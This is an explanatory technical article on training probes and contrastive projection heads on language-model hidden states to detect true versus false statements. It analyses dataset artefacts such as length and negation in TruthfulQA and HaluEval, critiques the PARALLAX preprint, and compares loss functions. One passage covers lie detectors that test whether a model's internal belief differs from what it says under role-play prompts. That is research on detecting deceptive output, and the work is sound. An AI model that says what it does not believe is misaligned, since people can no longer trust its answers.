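# Contrastive training of projection heads on language-model hidden states, and how to tell whether they learned truth or dataset artefacts

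## What a projection head is trained to do, and what separation can mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Since about 2022, researchers have searched these activations for a sign of whether a statement is true, partly in the hope of detecting a model's false output without checking it against an outside source. One tool for this is a projection head, a small network that maps the activations into a new, usually smaller, space. Training adjusts the head until it separates statements labelled true from those labelled false in that space, while the language model stays fixed.

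Such a head can separate the two labels without having learned truth, because training rewards any feature that separates them. If the false sentences in a dataset are longer, length will separate the labels as well as truth does. A dataset artefact is a feature that correlates with the label only because of how the dataset was made, and a shortcut is an artefact that a trained head relies on.

### From a statement to one vector per layer

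Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer before. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its main model, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A sentence of eight tokens therefore yields 8 × 32 = 256 hidden states, or about a million numbers.

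Training a projection head on statements requires a single vector per statement at each layer. Researchers usually keep only the hidden state of the final token. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the final token's state can reflect the whole statement. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, and Poulis and colleagues also use the final token.

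The alternative is pooling, which merges the vectors of several tokens into one, usually by averaging. For example, the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 0) average to (2, 2). *The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025) averages over all the tokens of a text at every layer.

The choice affects what a head can pick up. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, an earlier and unrelated paper with the same main title, used the hidden state over the closing full stop. When they used the last word instead, the vectors sometimes varied mainly by that word, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. An average has a different weakness, because words that have nothing to do with the claim also contribute to it.

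Much of this work uses teacher-forced text, meaning the model processes statements written by a person or a script rather than generating its own.

### Probes, projection heads and pairs

A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the statement is true. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a "truth direction", as *Truth is Universal* (2024) does.

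A projection head returns a vector rather than the single number a probe returns. Mir's head turns each pooled hidden state into a vector of 256 numbers. This vector doesn't by itself show whether a statement is true, so the user has to compare it with something else, such as the vector of another statement. Mir's method compares it with a sentence embedding, a vector that a separate model computes for the whole text. A second head maps this embedding into the same 256-dimensional space.

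The comparison is usually cosine similarity: multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose an untrained head with two output dimensions places three statements as follows:

- "Paris is in France" at (3, 4)
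- "Rome is in Italy" at (4, 3)
- "Paris is in Spain" at (5, 0)

All three vectors have length 5, so the two true statements have a similarity of (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and the two statements about Paris have a similarity of (3×5 + 4×0)/25 = 0.6. Such heads are trained with a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of positive pairs (here, the two true statements) and lowers that of negative pairs (a true and a false statement). After some training the false statement might sit at (0, −5), where its similarity is −0.8 to "Paris is in France" and −0.6 to "Rome is in Italy". Many contrastive losses also have a margin, a similarity below which a negative pair adds nothing to the loss. Mir sets it at −0.3, so neither of these negative pairs would move the vectors any further.

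Training uses the labels only to sort statements into pairs. If the true statements also share another property that the false ones lack, separating the vectors by that property groups them the same way as separating them by truth, and the loss is equally low.

### Origins

SimCLR, a 2020 method for learning image features without labels, made projection heads widely known. It makes two altered copies of each picture, runs both through an encoder network and then a small head, and trains the encoder and head together until the outputs for the two copies agree. The head is then discarded and the encoder kept. In the work on truth, a language model with fixed weights replaces the encoder, and researchers train and keep only the head. The use of paired opposite statements comes from a different method, contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent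 Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They completed each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", then trained a linear probe, without labels, to give the two versions probabilities of truth that add up to one and stay away from 0.5. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Because the two versions of a question differ in their last word as well as in their truth, Burns and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the word by subtracting the mean of the "Yes" group from that group and the mean of the "No" group from the other. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats a later objection that the most prominent difference remaining after this step need not be knowledge.

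The supervised approach goes back to Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics and trained a small network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, on the language model's hidden states. They tested it each time on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b. OPT-6.7b itself scored about 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked directly. Testing on a held-out topic guards against a classifier that has merely learned facts about cities or animals, but not against one that relies on features common to all six topics. The training sentences were affirmative, and later researchers found that the classifier failed on sentences containing "not".

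### Three measures of separation

Papers in this field mainly report AUROC, F1 and Cohen's d. Suppose a head scores six statements, with higher scores meaning "more likely true". The three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. There are nine ways to pick one of each, and the true statement scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the false statement scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the scores separate the two groups strongly, but the false statements score higher.

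F1 depends on a threshold. If we call every statement that scores above 0.5 true, we select the ones with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Two of these three are actually true, so precision is 2/3. There are three true statements in total, so recall is also 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises F1 to 0.86, although no score has changed. A classifier that calls all six statements true also gets an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 value is hard to judge without the threshold and the balance of the classes.

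Cohen's d is the difference between the two class means divided by their pooled standard deviation, a typical spread within a class. With means of 0.70 and 0.33 and a pooled standard deviation of 0.26, d is 1.42. Mir follows the convention that anything above 0.8 is a large effect. That is a lenient standard for a detector, because if both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.71, and a d of 3 is needed to reach 0.98.

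Mir reports an F1 of 0.92, an AUROC of 0.96 and a d of 2.97, all of which show wide separation. All three would be the same whether the score tracked truth or something that happens to accompany truth in the test data.

### Four readings of a separation

The feature that separates "true" from "false" statements could be the truth of the statement, whether the model would assert it, the probability the model assigns to the text, or a surface property of the dataset. Two sentences from a list in Azaria and Mitchell's paper show how these can differ.

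| | "The Earth is flat" | "The world is round and rotates" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | false | true |
| Assertion, as a default assistant | denies it | asserts it |
| Assertion, when told to play a flat-earther | asserts it | denies the roundness |
| Probability under OPT-6.7b | 5.27 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.96 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Length | 4 words | 6 words |

**Truth.** Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the factuality of declarative statements. Their definition excludes correct answers to questions, insincere opinions and falsehoods given on instruction ("answer this incorrectly"). There is some reason to expect a model to represent truth in this sense. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear beside other true ones, and false beside false, so telling them apart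 helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and later came to separate true from false statements linearly. However, Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with their data, because the statements are simple and uncontroversial.

**The model's own assertion.** In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when nothing gives it an incentive to lie. The models they tested answered factually as the assistant and contradicted those answers under prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". A head could follow either the default belief or the role's belief, and training data without role-play cannot distinguish the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) raises a similar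 problem for probes fitted only where the model answers truthfully, since the correct answer and the model's output are then the same. In its experiments, such probes still tracked the correct value at middle layers and inverted only in later layers. Truth is even harder to distinguish from default belief, because that requires statements the model is mistaken about, and von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the assistant got wrong.

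**Likelihood.** The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so added words and rare words lower it. OPT-6.7b gives "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of the true sentence compared with it. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier still scored the false sentence at 0.03 and the true one at 0.62, which suggests that it was not tracking likelihood alone, though the evidence comes from only a handful of examples. Truth and likelihood are much harder to tell apart in ordinary datasets. For statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still ranks "France" first among countries after "The city of Paris is not in". A head trained only on the affirmative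 sentences could therefore score well by tracking likelihood. Even a high AUROC does not rule this out. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for its truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B, but still lists coherence and likelihood among the things the probe may be tracking.

**Surface features.** A word count separates the sentences in the pair above, so a head could separate a whole dataset of such pairs using word count alone. Other surface features are less obvious. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on affirmative city statements and got nearly perfect results from the fourth layer on. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they scored almost every false statement above almost every true one. This is what one would expect if they had learned something like "this city and this country go together",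 regardless of the "not". Marks and Tegmark call this kind of feature "close association" and place it somewhere between surface wording and truth.

Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on its hidden states for statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the real weights. For those statements, the probes could not separate the classes using only the word information that an untrained network passes along, so the signal must come from the model's training on text. But the model also learns from that training which words are probable and which belong together, so the check does not rule out that the probes detect likelihood or close association instead of truth.

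## Preparing labelled statements, and how artefacts enter

A contrastive loss receives no information about truth except the labels, so the choice of statements determines which other features a head can learn instead. Researchers obtain labelled text in four main ways: editing true sentences into false ones, taking correct and incorrect answers from a benchmark, having another model write false answers, or grading answers from the model under study. Each method causes different surface features to correlate with the label.

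### Edited pairs

The true and false sentences that Azaria and Mitchell collected come mostly from tables of facts about cities, companies, animals and the like. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) lists between 612 and 1,458 sentences per topic, with half of them true in five topics and 53% in the sixth, inventions. Balanced labels don't guarantee balanced wording, so some researchers go further and match the sentences one by one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) defines a minimal pair as two sentences with the same subject and template that differ in exactly one content word, one true and one false. Here is such a pair:

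- "The French Revolution began in 1789" (true)
- "The French Revolution began in 1812" (false)

Both sentences have six words and 35 characters, the same grammar, and no negation or hedging, so a classifier that relies on length or style cannot distinguish them. The first five words produce identical hidden states in both sentences at every layer, so a head can only use the difference at the year. If each word is one token and the user averages over all six, the two pooled vectors differ by exactly one sixth of that difference.

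At the year, however, several things change together with truth. The two numbers occur with different frequency in ordinary text and in different company, 1789 near "French Revolution" and 1812 near "Napoleon" and "Russia". The likelihood of the sentence changes too. Because the first five words are the same, their probabilities cancel when we compare the sentences:

P(true sentence) / P(false sentence) = P("1789" | "The French Revolution began in") / P("1812" | "The French Revolution began in")

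Suppose the model gives 1789 a probability of 0.6 and 1812 a probability of 0.001. The true sentence is then 600 times as probable as the false one. In an unedited dataset, long sentences and rare names add noise to this comparison. The minimal edit removes that noise, so likelihood may track the label more closely.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* claims that subtracting one hidden state of a pair from the other cancels the shared topic and surface form and leaves the truth signal. The cancelling follows from how the pairs are built, but the difference also contains everything else that the changed word brings in.

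Word frequency is easier to fix. We can add a second pair, "The French invasion of Russia began in 1812" (true) and "The French invasion of Russia began in 1789" (false). Each year now appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so the year alone no longer predicts the label, although likelihood still predicts it in both pairs.

Testing whether the model knows each fact, a common quality check, can make this worse. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measures a know-rate, the share of facts that the model completes correctly within eight tokens when it always picks the most probable next token. The check is useful because a head can hardly find the truth of a fact that the model doesn't know. But when the completion begins with the true word, the model has ranked the start of that word above every alternative. Keeping only the known facts therefore selects pairs in which likelihood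 and truth agree.

Inserting "not" is the other common edit. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* avoids this edit because it changes the number of tokens and shifts every later position. If the researcher negates only true sentences, "not" also becomes a cue for the false class. Negating false sentences as well removes that cue. For example, *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) turns the false "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" into the true "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'".

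### Answer pairs from a benchmark: TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with several correct and incorrect reference answers. Its creators designed it to test whether models repeat human falsehoods, but its labels also make it convenient for training probes. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) follows earlier work in splitting it into 5,918 individually labelled question-answer pairs.

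In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, many incorrect options were paraphrases of one another. Only one option is correct, so a solver can eliminate options that mean the same thing, or choose the one that differs from the rest. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja described this weakness in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) and calculated that a small decision tree using such rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

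In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Evans and colleagues chose the incorrect answers by hand and kept them similar to the correct ones in format and length where possible. They also defended earlier results, arguing that if models had been exploiting the extra options, they should have scored better with them, yet nearly all models scored better on the new two-option version. This is a reasonable defence of scores from models that only answer the questions, but it does not cover a trained head, which receives the labels and can learn any pattern that correlates with them.

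Later tests found such patterns in the new version. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-4B to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it reached 83% accuracy on held-out items. Part of that accuracy may come from knowledge, since many TruthfulQA answers are full sentences that a model trained on enough text can judge without the question.

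In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ruled out knowledge as the source of accuracy by using a classifier with no knowledge of the facts. It is a logistic regression on six features of the answer text: whether the answer opens with a negation, the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the word count, the average token length and the share of distinct words. It reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715 on the 790 answer pairs of the new version.

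Most of that comes from negation. According to the project page of *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.592 without the negation features. The benchmark asks about misconceptions, and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "No" is often the appropriate answer. But a head trained on these answers may learn to treat negation as a sign of truth, even in text where it isn't. They trained a classifier on representations from Llama-3.2-3B using TruthfulQA and tested it on pairs of answers, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 63% on ordinary new pairs and 27% on pairs written so that the false answer had the negations and hedges.

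The way a researcher selects answers can widen the difference between the classes further. *HD-NDEs* (2025), which proposes a detector that follows the hidden states across a whole sentence, used the correct and incorrect answers to each question with the greatest Levenshtein distance between them. This distance is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so "1789" and "1812" are three apart. For comparison, the paper also used GPT-4o to rewrite some of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences into their opposites with minor changes of wording. It then tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which later papers call SAPLMA, on six models. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.68 on the rewritten company sentences and between 0.81 and 0.89 on TruthfulQA.

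*HD-NDEs* notes that its selection by distance made the TruthfulQA statements easier to separate. One mechanism is that a search for the greatest distance favours pairs of unequal length, because the distance between two texts is never smaller than the difference in their lengths. This helps a classifier if the longer answer usually carries the same label. The selection may not explain the whole gap, because the rewritten sentences also included negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which SAPLMA handles badly.

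### False answers written by another model: HaluEval

Detection papers often call an answer a hallucination when a model presents it as fact but it is false or the source text doesn't support it. Such answers are slow to collect, so many datasets contain ones that a model wrote on request. *HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT first to generate hallucinated answers from instructions and then to filter them, keeping the difficult ones.

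In its question-answering part, the correct answers come from an existing dataset and the hallucinated ones from ChatGPT, so any regularity in ChatGPT's style can reveal the label. Namjoo and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Their six text features reach an AUROC of 0.973, and length alone may be nearly enough to separate the two classes. Choosing the most plausible hallucinations did not correct the length difference, because a long answer can also be plausible.

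Matching the lengths would not fully fix the problem. On MedHallu, a medical dataset with model-generated hallucinated answers, word count alone gives 0.710 and the six features together give 0.821. Chandak and colleagues observed the same tendency in multiple-choice tests. Without seeing the questions, their classifier reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options because GPT-4 Turbo added more wrong ones, and where guessing gives 10%.

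Cues can also carry over from one dataset to another. HaluBench, a later benchmark, combines six source datasets, which *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as DROP, HaluEval, RAGTruth, FinanceBench, PubMedQA and COVIDQA. Namjoo and colleagues traced 10,000 of its 14,900 test items word for word to HaluEval, with the original labels. On those items the six features reach 0.971. A researcher who trains on HaluEval and tests on HaluBench is therefore still testing mostly on items that contain the same cue.

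### The model's own answers, graded afterwards

A model can also answer questions freely while a grader labels its answers as correct or incorrect. The same model writes both classes, so a detector can no longer infer the label from who wrote the text. This text is also closer than teacher-forced text to what a detector would process in use.

Features other than authorship can then predict the label. A model may fail mostly on obscure people or long calculations, so that topic predicts the label. It may also write longer or more hedged answers when it is unsure, so that length or hedging does. If researchers obtain false answers by instructing the model to lie, the instruction also predicts the label.

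The grader also adds errors. Having a correct reference answer matters more than the grader's size. Chandak and colleagues compared automatic grades with a rule-based check on difficult mathematics questions, using a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two graders always agree. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it had the reference answer. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it.

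Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge. When a model gives a false answer based on an association it learned in training, its internal process resembles correct recall. A head trained on graded answers may therefore detect missing knowledge but overlook errors that the model has learned thoroughly.

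It is also unclear how much such a head depends on the model having written the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on five models and applied each to the others' outputs. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that on the probe's own model. The paper attributes this to features of factuality that don't depend on the model. But wording and topic don't depend on the model either, so the result is equally compatible with a shortcut in the text.

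### PARALLAX: prewritten and generated answers compared

In *PARALLAX*, a May 2026 preprint, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from the way datasets are built. They evaluated 22 methods, using 6 corpora and 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with all the methods and corpora. The other eleven models were tested with a handful of methods on TruthfulQA and HaluBench.

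Hussain and Kantarcioglu class HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions as teacher-forced, and RAGTruth and HaluBench as live-generated. By "teacher-forced" they mean that the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, which is narrower than using prewritten text. HaluEval can also be used with only one of the two answers in each prompt, which is how *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, describes it. RAGTruth contains answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents and that experts then labelled.

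The preprint also introduces a method of its own, DRIFT, a supervised probe on how hidden states change between layers. It works as follows for Llama-3.3-70B:

1. Take the hidden states of the answer's tokens at layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 of 80, and average them over the tokens at each layer.
2. For each of the six possible pairs of layers, subtract one averaged vector from the other, which gives 8,192 numbers, and add the cosine similarity and the distance between them.
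3. Join the six results into one vector of 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers and train a logistic regression on it.

The subtraction appears to contribute little. A variant that joins the averaged hidden states without subtracting them has a mean AUROC of 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.883 on HaluBench across the 12 models, compared with 0.669 and 0.879 for DRIFT.

These are the preprint's AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B:

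| Corpus | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT, main table | DRIFT, transfer table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth | none | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The text control reaches 0.98 on HaluEval without using the model's hidden states, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a similar score is no evidence that a detector has found anything beyond differences in wording. When they reran DRIFT on HaluEval with responses that the model generated live, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They conclude that most established methods perform near chance once such artefacts are controlled, and that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the consistent exceptions.

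**What the text control compares.** The control represents each answer by its words, giving rarer words more weight (a scheme called TF-IDF), and computes a cosine similarity:

score = cos(TF-IDF of the hallucinated answer, TF-IDF of the reference answer)

The formula compares the two answers in each pair with each other. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so each pair has a single score. If both answers receive that score, the true and false classes have identical scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The reported 0.98 must come from a step that the formula omits. If that step compares each answer with the reference, a correct answer is compared with itself, and the control has access to the label.

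A low similarity can show that the two answers share few words, which leaves room for a cue, but not that the wording of a single answer reveals its label, which a head would need to exploit the cue. A high similarity does not rule out an artefact either. "It orbits the Sun" and "It does not orbit the Sun" share most of their words, yet "not" reveals the label if every false answer contains it.

For HaluEval, the test by Namjoo and colleagues provides the missing evidence, because it scores one answer at a time and still reaches 0.973. Their result on TruthfulQA also weakens the case for SAPLMA and DRIFT. Six text features score 0.715 there, slightly below the two probes on Llama-3.3-70B but above the probes' averages over all 12 models (0.706 for SAPLMA and 0.669 for DRIFT). The samples and data splits differ somewhat, but the probes do not clearly outperform a classifier that has no means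 of checking whether an answer is true.

DRIFT's drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is what we would expect if it had relied on wording. But live generation changes more than the wording, because the errors are now the model's own and someone has to label them anew. The lost 0.34 therefore combines the effect of the artefact with that of a harder task. SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval is puzzling, because a supervised probe should have little trouble with a dataset in which one class is five times as long as the other. The same method scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on HaluEval in the *HD-NDEs* experiments, and selection by edit distance seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

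**Numbers that disagree.** Several results in the preprint contradict one another:

- The text gives 0.57 as the highest AUROC of any method on RAGTruth. In the main table, activation variance, which measures how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers, scores 0.78.
- The text control on HaluBench is 0.77 in the main table and about 0.50 in a figure.
- Where the transfer table trains and tests DRIFT on the same corpus, its values should roughly match the main table. They are lower for all six corpora, and by 0.32 on HaluEval.
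- DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main table and 0.89 in a table meant to verify the high scores.
- The main text classes TruthfulQA as teacher-forced, while the appendices call it live-generated.

The 0.78 matters most, because the preprint's claim that no method works on RAGTruth holds only if that figure is a mistake. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the test set is the 20% that the preprint describes, it contains 100 answers, with about 31 in the smaller class. A method that guesses at random would then often score between 0.38 and 0.62, so the ranking of methods within that range means little.

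The main positive result, 0.91 on HaluBench, has a different weakness. About two thirds of HaluBench is HaluEval items with the length cue intact, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as live-generated. This would explain why the text control still reaches 0.77 there, and why DRIFT transfers better from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.725, than between any other two corpora. *PARALLAX* still gives good reason to distrust high scores on HaluEval, and independent evidence supports that conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that DRIFT or SAPLMA detects anything beyond wording.

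### Building a set

The following procedure applies to short factual statements, where a researcher has the most control over the wording.

1. **Start from a table of facts.** Choose relations with many interchangeable values, such as the year an event began or the country a city is in. Write the true and false statements from the same template.

2. **Make the false statements by exchanging values.** Give each event a year that belongs to another event in the table, so that every year appears equally often in true and false statements. Count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under study and exchange only values of equal length.

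3. **Negate both members of each pair.** One fact then yields four statements:

| Statement | Label | Words | Year the model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The French Revolution began in 1789 | true | 6 | yes |
| The French Revolution began in 1812 | false | 6 | no |
| The French Revolution did not begin in 1789 | false | 8 | yes |
| The French Revolution did not begin in 1812 | true | 8 | no |

Each year, each length and the word "not" now occur once with each label. Truth depends on the combination of year and negation, so a classifier that adds up a weight for each word scores exactly 0.5 on these four statements. The last column assumes that the model still gives 1789 the higher probability after "did not begin in", as Marks and Tegmark's results for negated city statements suggest. The true statement is then the more likely one in the first pair and the less likely one in the second.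 Matching within an affirmative pair cannot produce this reversal. Because "not" shifts the later tokens, comparisons that depend on position should use hidden states from statements of the same polarity.

4. **Balance compound statements separately.** If each half of an "either ... or" statement is true half the time, three quarters of the whole statements are true, and "or" becomes a cue. *Quantized but Deceptive?* follows earlier work in making each half true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. Both halves are then false with probability 0.71 × 0.71, about 0.5, and half of the statements are true.

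5. **Record what the model knows, but don't filter on it alone.** Keep the result of the completion check beside each fact, together with the log probability of each statement. A head's results can then be compared between known and unknown facts, and between pairs where likelihood favours the true statement and pairs where it doesn't.

6. **Split by fact, then by topic.** Keep all versions of a fact on the same side of the split, along with other facts about the same person or place. For TruthfulQA, this means splitting by question, since the 5,918 labelled pairs average about seven per question. Hold out at least one whole topic, and preferably one template as well, because a cue in a shared template survives a change of topic. When the test data come from another benchmark, search them for items copied from the training data.

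7. **Compare the classes before training.** Check word count, token count, negation, hedging and log probability for each label within each topic, and train a text-only baseline on single statements. If it scores well above 0.5, change the statements before training a head. A score near 0.5 covers only the features the baseline can use, a limit that Namjoo and colleagues also state for their own six.

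Free-form answers cannot be matched this closely. The nearest equivalent is to have the same author write both the true and false answers under the same length limit, then select pairs so that the true answer is the longer one in about half of them.

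## Choosing the contrastive or margin loss

A head can use any feature that separates the labels in the dataset, and the loss determines how strongly each pair of statements changes the head. The five most common losses all operate on the head's output vectors, usually after rescaling each vector to length 1 so that the cosine similarity of two vectors equals their dot product.

The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as a pair's similarity rises. Training raises the similarity if the gradient is negative and lowers it if the gradient is positive. If the gradient is zero, the pair has no influence. In the formulas below, p is the similarity of a positive pair and n is that of a negative pair. The examples all use one statement, called the anchor, with p = 0.6 and n = 0.1.

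### What counts as a pair

If any two statements with the same label count as a positive pair, then two false statements do too, even though they may share only their falsity and whatever artefact the dataset gave them. A researcher who doubts that the model represents falsity as a single property can leave these pairs out.

Mir instead pairs each text's hidden state with the same text's sentence embedding. The pair is positive if the text is factual and negative if it is a hallucination. The loss never compares two texts. The similarity works like a classifier's output, with a target of 1 for factual texts and any value below a threshold for hallucinations.

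### The pairwise margin loss and the triplet loss

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun introduced the pairwise margin loss in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (2006). It uses the straight-line distance D between two output vectors and a margin m:

positive pair: ½ D²

negative pair: ½ max(0, m − D)²

The gradient with respect to D is D for a positive pair, so the pull grows with distance. For a negative pair, the gradient is −(m − D) inside the margin and zero outside it. For vectors of length 1, D² = 2 − 2s, where s is the similarity, so the positive pair in the example is 0.89 apart and the negative pair is 1.34 apart. With m = 1, the positive pair adds 0.40 to the loss, and the negative pair adds nothing because it is outside the margin.

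The triplet loss compares the anchor's distance to one positive with its distance to one negative:

max(0, D(anchor, positive)² − D(anchor, negative)² + m) = max(0, 2n − 2p + m)

With m = 0.2, the example gives max(0, 0.2 − 1.2 + 0.2) = 0, so the triplet contributes no gradient. When a triplet violates the margin, the gradient is −2 for p and +2 for n, however large the violation. The loss depends only on the difference between the similarities p and n, so a triplet with p = −0.2 and n = −0.7 also has zero loss. A head trained this way may therefore need a different threshold for each anchor.

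### InfoNCE and the supervised contrastive loss

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares one positive with many negatives at once:

−ln [ e^(p/τ) / (e^(p/τ) + Σ e^(n/τ)) ]

The sum runs over all the negatives, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the positive from all the candidates. With the example's single negative, the loss is 0.31 at τ = 0.5 and 0.0008 at τ = 0.07.

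Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the gradients. The gradient for a negative is its exponential divided by the whole denominator, then divided by τ. The gradient for the positive is equal in size to the sum of the gradients for all the negatives, and opposite in sign.

InfoNCE allows only one positive per anchor, whereas half of a batch of labelled statements may have the anchor's label. (A batch is the set of examples that training processes in one step.) The supervised contrastive loss, often called SupCon, uses all of them. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, define it for each anchor as the average over the positives of

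−ln [ e^(p/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

where the sum now runs over every other example in the batch, positive or negative. The gradient for a negative is again its share divided by τ. For a positive it is (share − 1/P)/τ, where P is the number of positives. A positive that already has more than an equal share therefore gets pushed away slightly, and the loss is lowest when all statements with one label sit at the same point.

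The average has to stay outside the logarithm. When Khosla and colleagues moved it inside, a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. They attribute the drop to the factor 1/P, which no longer affects the gradient when it is inside the logarithm.

Even on images, contrastive training was only modestly more accurate than ordinary classification training with cross-entropy loss. Khosla and colleagues report 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet for their larger network, 0.8 percentage points above the best published cross-entropy result for that architecture. They discarded the projection head after training, as in SimCLR. Work on truth keeps the head, so the image results support that use only indirectly.

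### The squared cosine loss, and a head that has learned nothing

The squared cosine loss, which Mir uses, sets a target for each similarity directly:

positive pair: (1 − p)²

negative pair: max(0, n + m)²

The total loss is the mean of the positive average and the negative average. With m = 0.2, the positive pair in the example contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and the negative pair 0.3² = 0.09, for a mean of 0.125. Before averaging, the gradients are −2(1 − p) = −0.8 and 2(n + m) = 0.6. A negative pair contributes until its similarity falls below −m, so the same two pairs that satisfy the triplet loss still produce a nonzero loss here.

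Whether 0.125 is good depends on what a useless head would score. Suppose a head gives every pair the same similarity c, whatever the label. Its loss is

½ [(1 − c)² + (c + m)²]

The derivative with respect to c is −(1 − c) + (c + m), which is zero at c = (1 − m)/2. Both terms and the loss then equal ((1 + m)/2)². For m = 0.2, the best constant similarity is 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. Mir's two heads could reach this loss by each returning a fixed vector regardless of the input.

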